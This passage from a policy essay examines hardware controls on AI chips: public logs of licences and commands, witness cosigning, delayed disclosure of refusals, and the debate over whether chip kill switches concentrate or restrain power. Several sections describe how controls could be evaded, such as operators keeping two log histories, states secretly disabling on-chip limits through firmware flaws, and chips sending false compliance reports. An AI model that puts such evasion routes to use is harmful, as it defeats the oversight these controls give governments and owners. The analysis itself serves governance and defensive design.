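People can also miss important entries among routine ones. Yang and Nakarikanti report in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* that Cloudflare monitors the logs for more than 650,000 domains, but some customers had stopped reading its alerts because nearly all were about normal renewals. Cloudflare now compares each new certificate with its own records and sends an alert only if it didn't issue the certificate. A chip owner could use similar software to compare log entries with its own licence requests.

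### Two histories and the witnesses

A dishonest operator could keep two versions of a log. Suppose a controller that runs the log wants to slow down B's chips secretly. It adds the slowdown command to a private version, signs that version's root, and sends B's chips a valid inclusion proof. Everyone else sees a version that omits the command but also has a signed root and valid proofs. Detecting the fraud requires comparing the two roots, which a chip with no network connection can't do by itself.

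Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and conclude that users have to trust each log's operator. In *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) propose using independent witnesses instead. Each witness stores the last root it signed, and signs a new one only after a consistency proof shows that entries have only been added to the log. A chip could check the witnesses' signatures offline, and would accept a root only if enough witnesses had signed it.

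Suppose there are ten witnesses and a chip requires seven signatures. Two conflicting roots would need 14 signatures, so at least four witnesses would have to sign both. Three dishonest witnesses therefore wouldn't be enough for the operator to keep two histories, and the log would still work if three witnesses were absent. In general, tolerating *f* dishonest witnesses requires 3*f* + 1 witnesses.

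In a test with simulated long-distance delays, Syta and colleagues collected signatures from more than 8,000 witnesses in about two seconds and combined them into a single short signature. Adding the system to an existing log server took about 315 lines of code and less than a week of one person's time.

Witnesses would also gain some power over the chips. If four of the ten refused to sign, no new licence would be valid, and eventually every licensed chip would stop. But the witnesses sign only the root, which covers everyone's entries, so they couldn't stop B's chips alone. The log's operator could, by refusing to add B's licences. This would be harder if chips accepted proofs from any of several logs with different operators.

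### Logs of software and firmware

Apple uses a public log to protect Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests too demanding for a phone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a user's device sends data only to servers that can prove they are running software listed in the log. An insider who wanted to install spying software on a server would have to log it first, or devices would not send data to that server. Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it so that researchers can inspect it. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes extending the service to Nvidia GPUs in Google's cloud, so whether some data-center AI chips receive work already depends partly on this kind of log.

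Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* describes a similar log for the company's Android applications released after May 1, 2026. The log shows which versions Google meant to release, which a signature can't do. A version made for one person's phone would either appear in the log or be conspicuously missing from it. Google provides tools for checking whether a version is logged, whereas Apple's devices check their log automatically.

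An automatic check would suit chip firmware, because a manufacturer could otherwise secretly give one customer's chips a version that ignored the regulator's licences. If chips loaded only firmware recorded in the public log, other customers and the regulator could see that a second version existed, though they would need to inspect it to find out what it did.

### Chips that ignore unlogged commands

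A chip could enforce logging for every command in the same way:

1. The controller signs the command and sends it to the log.
2. The operator adds it and calculates a new root.
3. The witnesses check that the log has only grown, and sign the root.
4. The controller sends the chip the command, an inclusion proof and the signed root.
5. The chip obeys only if the signatures are valid and the proof leads to that root.

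These steps need take only seconds, so they would hardly delay an emergency order.

The guarantee processor in a FlexHEG could make these checks easily, because it runs general-purpose programs. The tiny licence-checking circuits in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* would have less room for them. That design would also need 2 billion licences a day for a million chips with 1,000 circuits each, if every circuit's licence were renewed twice a day. Logging one entry per chip at each renewal, instead of one per licence, would reduce the log to 2 million entries a day.

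Mandatory logging would be useless if the chip had a hidden way to receive unlogged commands. Petrie and Aarne therefore want outsiders to be able to verify that a FlexHEG has no secret means of surveillance or control. For chips with built-in off-switches, *Embedded Off-Switches* suggests taking apart a sample of finished chips and comparing their circuits with the approved design.

The log would also help catch a thief who had stolen the signing key. The thief could still sign licences for smuggled chips but would have to log them, and the controller would see licences it hadn't issued. If the controller couldn't replace the key, the log's operator could stop accepting licences for those chips. That would require rules allowing the operator to reject validly signed entries, and the operator could misuse that power against B.

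### When a refusal leaves no entry

Mandatory logging exposes commands, but a controller can stop chips with expiring licences without sending a command. It can decline to sign B's next licences, which leaves nothing to log.

One solution is to publish a licensing schedule and compare the log with it. The controller might promise every registered chip a new 30-day licence at least three days before the old one ran out. If B had 25,000 chips and the log showed only 20,000 new licences, 5,000 would be missing. The log would also show whether the controller had started issuing shorter licences, perhaps in preparation for a shutdown. However, a missing licence doesn't prove that the controller refused one, because B might have scrapped the chip or not applied.

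Another solution is to log the requests. B would add its own request to the log, and the controller would have perhaps 48 hours to add either a licence or a signed refusal with reasons. The controller couldn't then claim that the request had never arrived. If the log contained the licence itself, B could copy it from there, so a chipmaker couldn't stop B's chips by failing to deliver it.

The controller might still ignore the request, since B's chips would stop either way. To prevent this, chips could keep running for an extra week if a request had gone unanswered. The controller would then have to log a signed refusal to stop them on time. B might try to hide the refusal from its chips, so it would have to prove to them that the log didn't contain one. B couldn't prove this efficiently with an ordinary log, but it could with one sorted by request number. If the answers to requests 4710 and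 4712 are next to each other, there is no answer to request 4711.

The extra week could let a dangerous AI system keep running if a cyberattack had knocked the controller offline. For 12-hour licences, the extension would have to be a few hours at most, since a week would defeat their purpose.

None of this would reveal a successful threat, like the earlier one against C, because the log would show only normal renewals.

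### Secrecy and delayed disclosure

A completely public log would let rivals follow B's purchases and let a foreign army see how many chips a military laboratory was using, and perhaps where they were. If the controller suspended chips because of a security flaw, attackers might learn of the flaw from the log before the owners had fixed it. Smugglers would learn less from published refusals, since they would notice anyway when their chips stopped.

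The log could therefore show some fields immediately and hide others for a while. An entry refusing B's request might look like this:

| Field | Example | Who could read it at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of entry | Refusal | Everyone |
| Request answered | No. 4711, logged February 26 | Everyone |
| Date of decision | February 27 | Everyone |
| Number of chips | 25,000 | Everyone, except for military sites |
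| Owner, site and serial numbers | B's data center and its chips | B and a court |
| Effect | No licences from March 1 to March 31 | Everyone |
| Legal power | The section of the law | Everyone |
| Detailed reasons | A failed security inspection | B and a court |
| Signers | The agency and two other key holders | Everyone |
| Disclosure date | May 28 | Everyone |

The public log would contain only a commitment to the hidden fields, which is a hash computed from their contents and a secret random number, as in the registry design described earlier. The controller would reveal the contents and the number later.

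*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) proposes a system like this for secret court orders in the United States. Investigators often need a judge's order to obtain a suspect's data from a technology company, and the judge may seal the order so that the suspect doesn't find out. Google alone received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement agencies in 2016. Courts often forget to unseal the orders afterwards, so some stay secret indefinitely.

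In the proposed system, the judge immediately publishes a commitment to each order and the date the seal expires. The investigators publish a commitment to their request, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches an order. In 2016, a Brooklyn prosecutor was accused of forging judges' signatures to eavesdrop for about a year, which this system would have made harder.

The courts could also publish totals without revealing individual cases. Each judge would split a number into 12 random-looking shares and send one to each of 12 appeals courts, which would calculate the total together. In a simulation with 1,000 judges, the appeals courts' part of the calculation took less than 20 seconds. National licensing agencies could use the same method to publish a worldwide total of refused chips without revealing each country's figure.

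Frankle and colleagues concede that technology alone can't ensure that a log matches what happened. If the investigators and the company both wanted to break the rules, they could exchange the data and log nothing. Chips could partly prevent this by rejecting any unlogged licence, even if the controller and the owner both wanted them to accept it. A zero-knowledge proof might also show that a refusal followed from a secret inspection report, but it couldn't show that the report was honest.

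The courts may never use such a system. In 2018, MIT News reported that the researchers were exploring a prototype with federal judges. *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters* (2024), which studies another kind of secret demand for data, still describes cryptographic mechanisms like this one as ideas for Congress to consider.

Apple's 90-day delay may be reasonable for publishing software, but it could be too long for chips because a coup could be over in a day. The public should therefore learn at once that a refusal exists and how many chips it affects, even if the reasons stay secret for months. B should be able to read the whole entry immediately, except any evidence that only a court may see. A legal maximum would stop the controller from extending the delay forever, and a court should keep a copy of the contents in case the controller claims to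 have lost the random number.

Log entries can reveal information even when their contents are unreadable. Frankle and colleagues note that in a quiet district, criminals might change their behavior if they saw that a particular judge had approved surveillance. Similarly, a sudden increase in licences might reveal a large military purchase. The controller could add dummy entries to hide the increase, but then nobody could use the log to count real licences.

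### Who has to act on the evidence

A log can help people detect abuse but can't stop it. Laurie and colleagues say the same of Certificate Transparency, which doesn't prevent an authority from issuing a false certificate. *SoK* (2023), a survey of log-based transparency, therefore treats outside ways to contest decisions and hold operators accountable as essential, alongside the logs.

Certificate Transparency works largely because browser makers can punish an authority that breaks the rules. After the Symantec case, Google demanded an outside audit and required Symantec to log all new certificates from June 2016. Google's products might have shown warnings about sites that used unlogged certificates, which would have driven away Symantec's customers. Chip owners couldn't put the same pressure on a government agency, because they couldn't take their business to another licensing authority.

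A judge could only order the agency to sign, so somebody else would need the power to restore B's licences. The most direct remedy would be a backup signer, perhaps a court in an allied country, whose licences B's chips would accept for 30 days at a time. The backup signer could read the log, hear the agency's reasons, and decide whether to overrule the refusal. A bad decision might keep a dangerous AI system running.

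If the head of government was behind the refusal, the agency and the domestic courts might both be under pressure. The log would still give legislators, foreign governments and B's customers evidence that was hard to dismiss as a technical fault, but it would be up to them to act on it.

They might not have much time. In the 1.1.1.1 case, someone raised the problem publicly on September 1, 2025, but Cloudflare mishandled two private reports and began investigating only on September 3. Fina revoked the last certificates the next morning, three days after the first public post, although nobody involved was trying to keep them valid. If a controller stopped renewing B's licences and the response also took three days, 90% of B's chips would still be running if the licences lasted 30 days, but all of them would have been off for two and a half days if the licences lasted 12 hours.

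## Whether hardware controls raise or lower the risk of concentrated power

A public log can't make anyone act on what it reveals, and the other safeguards have gaps too. Some critics conclude that nobody should build remote controls into AI chips. Supporters answer that power over AI could become concentrated without such controls, and that well-designed controls might help prevent that concentration.

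### The case that controls raise the risk

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* appeared in August 2025, days after China's internet regulator summoned the company over the H20 chip. It argues that a hardwired kill switch would be "an open invitation for disaster". Nvidia's GPUs are in MRI machines, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, so anyone who took control of the switch could do great harm. The company compares such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

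The main precedent Nvidia cites is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government could bypass the encryption with keys held in escrow. Researchers found flaws that could let outsiders tamper with the system, and Nvidia adds that the mere existence of a back door made people trust the system less.

The Clipper comparison only partly fits an off-switch. Stolen Clipper keys could have exposed private conversations permanently, whereas a stolen signing key for operating licences would only let the thief keep chips running. An attacker could still stop the chips by blocking the delivery of licences. Nvidia also already has a single point of control, since its recent data-center GPUs load only firmware that it has signed. According to CSIS, the draft Chip Security Act excludes consumer hardware and edge devices, which would probably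 leave out most cars and scanners.

These replies address the fear of hackers better than the fear of whoever lawfully holds the keys. Castro points out that American policymakers would be outraged if a foreign government could shut down computers in the United States, and thinks they should reject kill switches so as not to give the idea "even a veneer of legitimacy". If every country that exported chips demanded its own switch, importers would depend on the goodwill of several governments. Castro objects much less to fixed sets, a RAND proposal that restricts which other chips a chip can communicate with, or how fast. This limits the size of the cluster a buyer can build, but doesn't give anyone a way to stop the chips later.

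Kellerman thinks the United States could gain a lot of power even from a law that required only tracking. The version of the Chip Security Act he quotes would let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. He thinks that in wartime the government could plausibly order exporters to disable chips remotely. He is responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who see tracking and deactivation as a way for bitter adversaries to avoid shared catastrophes. Kellerman calls this admirable but expects the tools to help one adversary coerce the others.

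Export Compliance Daily (2025) reports that other critics also expect tracking to lead to stronger controls. The bill's clause on additional mechanisms, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy criticizes, gives them some grounds to expect this.

Hardware controls could also give companies more power. An opinion article, *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, warns that chip designers and manufacturers might decide how customers can use their chips, which would make it harder for new competitors to enter a concentrated market.

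In 2026, an opinion piece in CyberScoop argued against the AI Kill Switch Act by comparing it to the Clipper Chip. The comparison is looser there, because the act would have companies stop their own systems and wouldn't give the government a key.

### The case that controls lower it

Aarne and Petrie think governments are unlikely to adopt anything like FlexHEGs unless they come to believe that some AI is as powerful and dangerous as nuclear technology. Governments that believed this would probably impose oversight anyway, and the hardware could make that oversight more private and more multilateral. Without it, inspectors might need to see a developer's code and data to check a training run. A FlexHEG could prove that the run stayed below a limit without revealing either. It could also require several states to agree on the limit.

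Barnett gives a reason to start hardware controls early. To restrain training, governments mainly have to monitor large data centers. But once someone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would also have to monitor small clusters that could run it. Deleting the model wouldn't solve this, because nobody could prove to other states that no copies remained. A government that waited might therefore need much wider powers over computing. However, Barnett says that slowing AI takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it, so starting early would give a bad government those tools sooner.

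Hardware might also restrain a state that was far ahead. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could grow until nobody else could catch up. Aarne and Petrie suggest several guarantees that a leading state could offer its rivals:

- It could accept a cap on the compute used to train each model, although better algorithms would still let it improve.
- It could accept a cap on its total data-center compute, which would need only good tracking of chips.
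- It could share its best models. Another state would run them privately on its own FlexHEG chips, which would prevent it from copying the weights or removing the safeguards.
- It could promise not to develop technology that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents.

Sharing models would do the most to spread capability, because the leader couldn't take them back, whereas it could cut off access to a cloud service at any time. The leader would give up the least by making the promise about nuclear deterrents, but that would probably also protect other states the least in the long run, because they might be too far behind to object by the time someone invented an unforeseen weapon.

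In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that it is unclear why the country leading in AI would agree to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China to avoid a race and later pause development for five years. The plan would give China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Friedman thinks Washington would probably reject. But a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like "technologically enforced containment". Better verification would not resolve this disagreement over who should be ahead.

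*The Open-Weight Paradox* supports hardware controls for a different reason: they could replace restrictions on releasing models. It cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer GPUs. For most other countries, downloadable models are one of the few ways to have AI of their own. If checks built into chips made governments willing to keep allowing such models, the controls would spread AI capability. But the countries relying on these models would then depend on whoever could change the checks.

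### Who would hold the keys first

Both sides could be right about different designs. Petrie and colleagues write that anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set a FlexHEG's rules. If only the owner can set them, nobody else gains power over the chip. Giving that power to one government creates the problem Kellerman describes, while requiring rivals to agree on the rules might have the effect Aarne and Petrie hope for.

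Sastry and colleagues take a similar view of compute governance in general, writing that "subtle details of design and implementation" could determine whether a policy does more good than harm.

This view is sensible, but the safer designs may arrive last. Ansari finds that the mechanisms most needed for verifying treaties are the least mature. Petrie and colleagues expect the parts of a FlexHEG to come first from commercial demand for security and from US export controls, with international governance following. The United States would therefore probably hold the keys to the first working version, and it would have to give up some of that power for international governance to follow. It might do so to bring Chinese chips under the same rules or to stop customers from switching to Huawei, but it would have less reason to if it was far ahead in AI.

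### A simple test

Suppose that dominance means one government, company or small group gaining lasting power over AI that nobody else can check. Let *p* be the chance of this without hardware controls, *s* the share of that chance that the controls would prevent, and *a* the chance of dominance that they would add. With controls, the total risk is

*p* × (1 − *s*) + *a*

so the controls reduce the risk only if

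*p* × *s* > *a*

For example, if *p* is 10% and *s* is 30%, the controls prevent 3 percentage points of risk, so they help only if they add less than that. The table gives the limit for *a* in percentage points. All the numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities.

| Chance of dominance without controls | Controls prevent 10% of it | Controls prevent 30% | Controls prevent 50% |
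| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 20% | 2 | 6 | 10 |

People who think dominance is likely anyway can accept more added risk, which may explain part of the disagreement.

One way to estimate *a* is to multiply the chance that someone abuses the controls by the chance that the abuse leads to lasting dominance. If these are 20% and 10%, *a* is 2 percentage points, below the limit of 3. If a single agency held the key and abuse was twice as likely, *a* would be 4 points, and the controls would do more harm than good.

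Covering more chips wouldn't necessarily help. If doubling the coverage doubled both the risk a scheme prevents and the risk it adds, a scheme that adds more risk than it prevents would do twice as much net harm.

The test treats dominance by any party as equally bad. An American official might fear Chinese dominance far more than American dominance, while a developer in India might fear both. The test also leaves out the risk of AI catastrophe, which is the main reason for many of these proposals. A government might reasonably accept a slightly higher risk of dominance in exchange for a much lower risk of catastrophe.

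### Would rivals keep an agreement?

If an international agreement collapsed into a race, the winner might become dominant, so *s* depends partly on whether states would keep their agreements. In Aarne and Petrie's model of two equal states, described earlier, a state gains from breaking an agreement only if it has at least a 74% chance of winning the race (they round this to 75%). This assumes that winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, which they treat as an upper limit, and that the race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, which they treat as a lower limit. They think quick detection of cheating could keep the chance of winning below that threshold for the first state to break the agreement.

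The value of 1.5 is a compromise. Aarne and Petrie think a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount might value winning at 2 to 10, while one content with its position might value it near 1. They base the 10% on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, who gave a median estimate of at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Their figure is higher because they expect an uncoordinated race to be more dangerous and because they also count smaller catastrophes.

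The result is very sensitive to the value of winning. If winning is worth 5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a state gains by breaking the agreement whenever its chance of winning is above 22%. At the other extreme, if the risk of catastrophe is above 1 − 1/*U*, where *U* is the value of winning, breaking the agreement never pays. For *U* = 1.5, that is a risk of 33%. (Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as 1/*U*, which doesn't follow from their own formula.)

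The model also gives losing the race a value of 0, the same as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.5, a state would need only a 61% chance of winning, rather than 74%, for breaking the agreement to be worthwhile.

The assumption that the two states are equal is also a simplification. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that states' incentives may be sensitive to the gap between the leader and the next state. With *U* still at 1.5, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would join only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above 17%. The other state could offer concessions to make joining more attractive.

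Other models differ on whether restraint is possible. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each state values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone becomes less secure, and both end up racing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), losing control of AI can be worse for a state than defeat by a rival. If states fear losing control enough, both prefer to pause. If they fear it less, both may race, especially when they are nearly level, or the leader may pause while the other state tries to overtake it.

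*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how a pause between a leader and a follower that starts six months behind can become harder to sustain over time. If the follower secretly resumed development at the start, it would need 12 months to catch up, because it progresses mostly by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. But if compute keeps growing during the pause, the follower would need only 5.7 months by the end of the second year. The leader would then have less time to respond, so deterring the follower would take more monitoring. In Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive to sustain the agreement after 18.9 months. Halving its cost extends this to 31.8 months, still well short of Plan A's five years. Hardware could therefore help an agreement last longer just by making monitoring cheaper, though these numbers come from an invented scenario.

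None of these models covers how a government might abuse hardware controls at home. Two governments could fully comply with an agreement while each used operating licences to control its own country's developers.

### When one side escapes the rules

Shared rules can make one state dominant if it secretly disables the controls on its own chips. Suppose that states X and Y agree that no training run may exceed 10²⁶ operations, and every chip enforces the limit. X then secretly disables the limit on 100,000 H100s. In 195 days, X could train a model with five times the permitted compute, while Y's chips would still enforce the limit.

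How quickly X could free its chips depends on the kind of flaw. If X had to open each chip and alter it by hand, 100 teams that each altered ten chips a day would need 100 days to free 100,000 chips, and Y's intelligence agencies might well notice. With a flaw in the firmware, X might free all the chips in an afternoon. The chips could also send false reports that they were obeying the rules, so Y would have to rely on other evidence, such as power use or spies.

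Discovering the cheating wouldn't immediately help Y, because X could veto any update that raised the limit. Y would have to find its own way around the limit or make new chips without it, and X could extend its lead in the meantime.

AI is now good at finding weaknesses in software, so the state with the best AI would probably have the best chance of finding such a flaw. The rules might therefore fail to the advantage of the state they were most needed to restrain.

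Aarne and Petrie propose several defenses. If inspectors tested one in every thousand finished devices, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 that X had sabotaged. This wouldn't reveal a subtle flaw in the design of every device. Each side could also build its own guarantee processor. Every chip would contain both processors and lock if they disagreed, so X would have to defeat Y's processor as well as its own. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the cost of the security features from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. Both sides would still have to trust the part that compared the two processors.

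The agreement could also let either state lift the limit on its own chips after a public announcement. Y could then respond quickly if it caught X cheating. But either state could also leave the agreement whenever it liked, so the agreement would lose much of the stability that enforcement in the chips was meant to provide.

### What would governments do otherwise?

The value of *p* should describe what would realistically happen without hardware controls, which may include other forms of government control. The American Action Forum takes the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models as a sign that export controls are evolving to cover AI systems. Shared hardware controls could plausibly reduce the risk if the alternative is one government issuing such orders by itself, or taking over the leading developers in an emergency.

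The AI Kill Switch Act is weaker evidence that alarmed governments will act anyway, because it was drafted before the news of the Hugging Face break-in and Congress hasn't passed it.

Aarne and Petrie's argument also assumes that governments will adopt the hardware only if they are already very alarmed, but current events suggest otherwise. Congress is considering chip tracking mainly because of smuggling, and Foster plans to propose operating licences for advanced GPUs in 2027. The United States could therefore get an off-switch without ever being alarmed enough to impose drastic oversight by other means. The switch would then add to the government's powers rather than replace a worse one. Even an alarmed government might keep its older powers after gaining the new one.

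### Would the safeguards survive a crisis?

Suppose the controls add 1 percentage point of risk if safeguards such as shared keys and public logs hold, and 8 points if those safeguards fail. If the limit for *a* is 3 points, the controls reduce the risk only if the safeguards have less than about a 29% chance of failing.

Governments have the best excuse to override safeguards in an emergency, when frightened people may let them. Aarne and Petrie suggest writing limits on the system into national laws or even constitutions, which might restrain a government that still obeyed its courts. To restrain one that didn't, the safeguards would have to be in chips it couldn't easily alter, and enough of the keys would have to be abroad. Allies who held those keys might share the government's fear, though.

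It is hard to test in advance how the key holders would behave in a war, because years of routine licence renewals would show little beyond the fact that the system worked in ordinary times.

### Would verification be enough?

Verification would avoid much of the added risk if it could address the dangers on its own. Aarne and Petrie conclude that a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable than one enforced by chips, as long as it dealt with the risks that motivated it. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also favors developing verification technology while avoiding a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse.

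Verification works only if someone can punish violations. Petrie and colleagues argue that enforcement in the chips could help where ordinary deterrence fails, such as against terrorists who don't care about punishment or powerful states that can resist it. Verification would also fail if a violator could gain a decisive advantage within hours, because evidence of the violation would come too late. Aarne and Petrie thought such a rapid gain implausible in 2025, but it becomes more plausible as AI does more of the work of AI research.

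Verification can also turn into enforcement. Castro points out that under CNAS's proposal, owners who refused to report how they used their chips could lose their operating licences. Even without licences, a FlexHEG that at first only produced evidence could start blocking work after a firmware update. A manufacturer could reduce this danger by letting owners decline updates, or by leaving out the circuits needed to stop the chip. The network taps described earlier would be safer still, because they cannot switch off chips.
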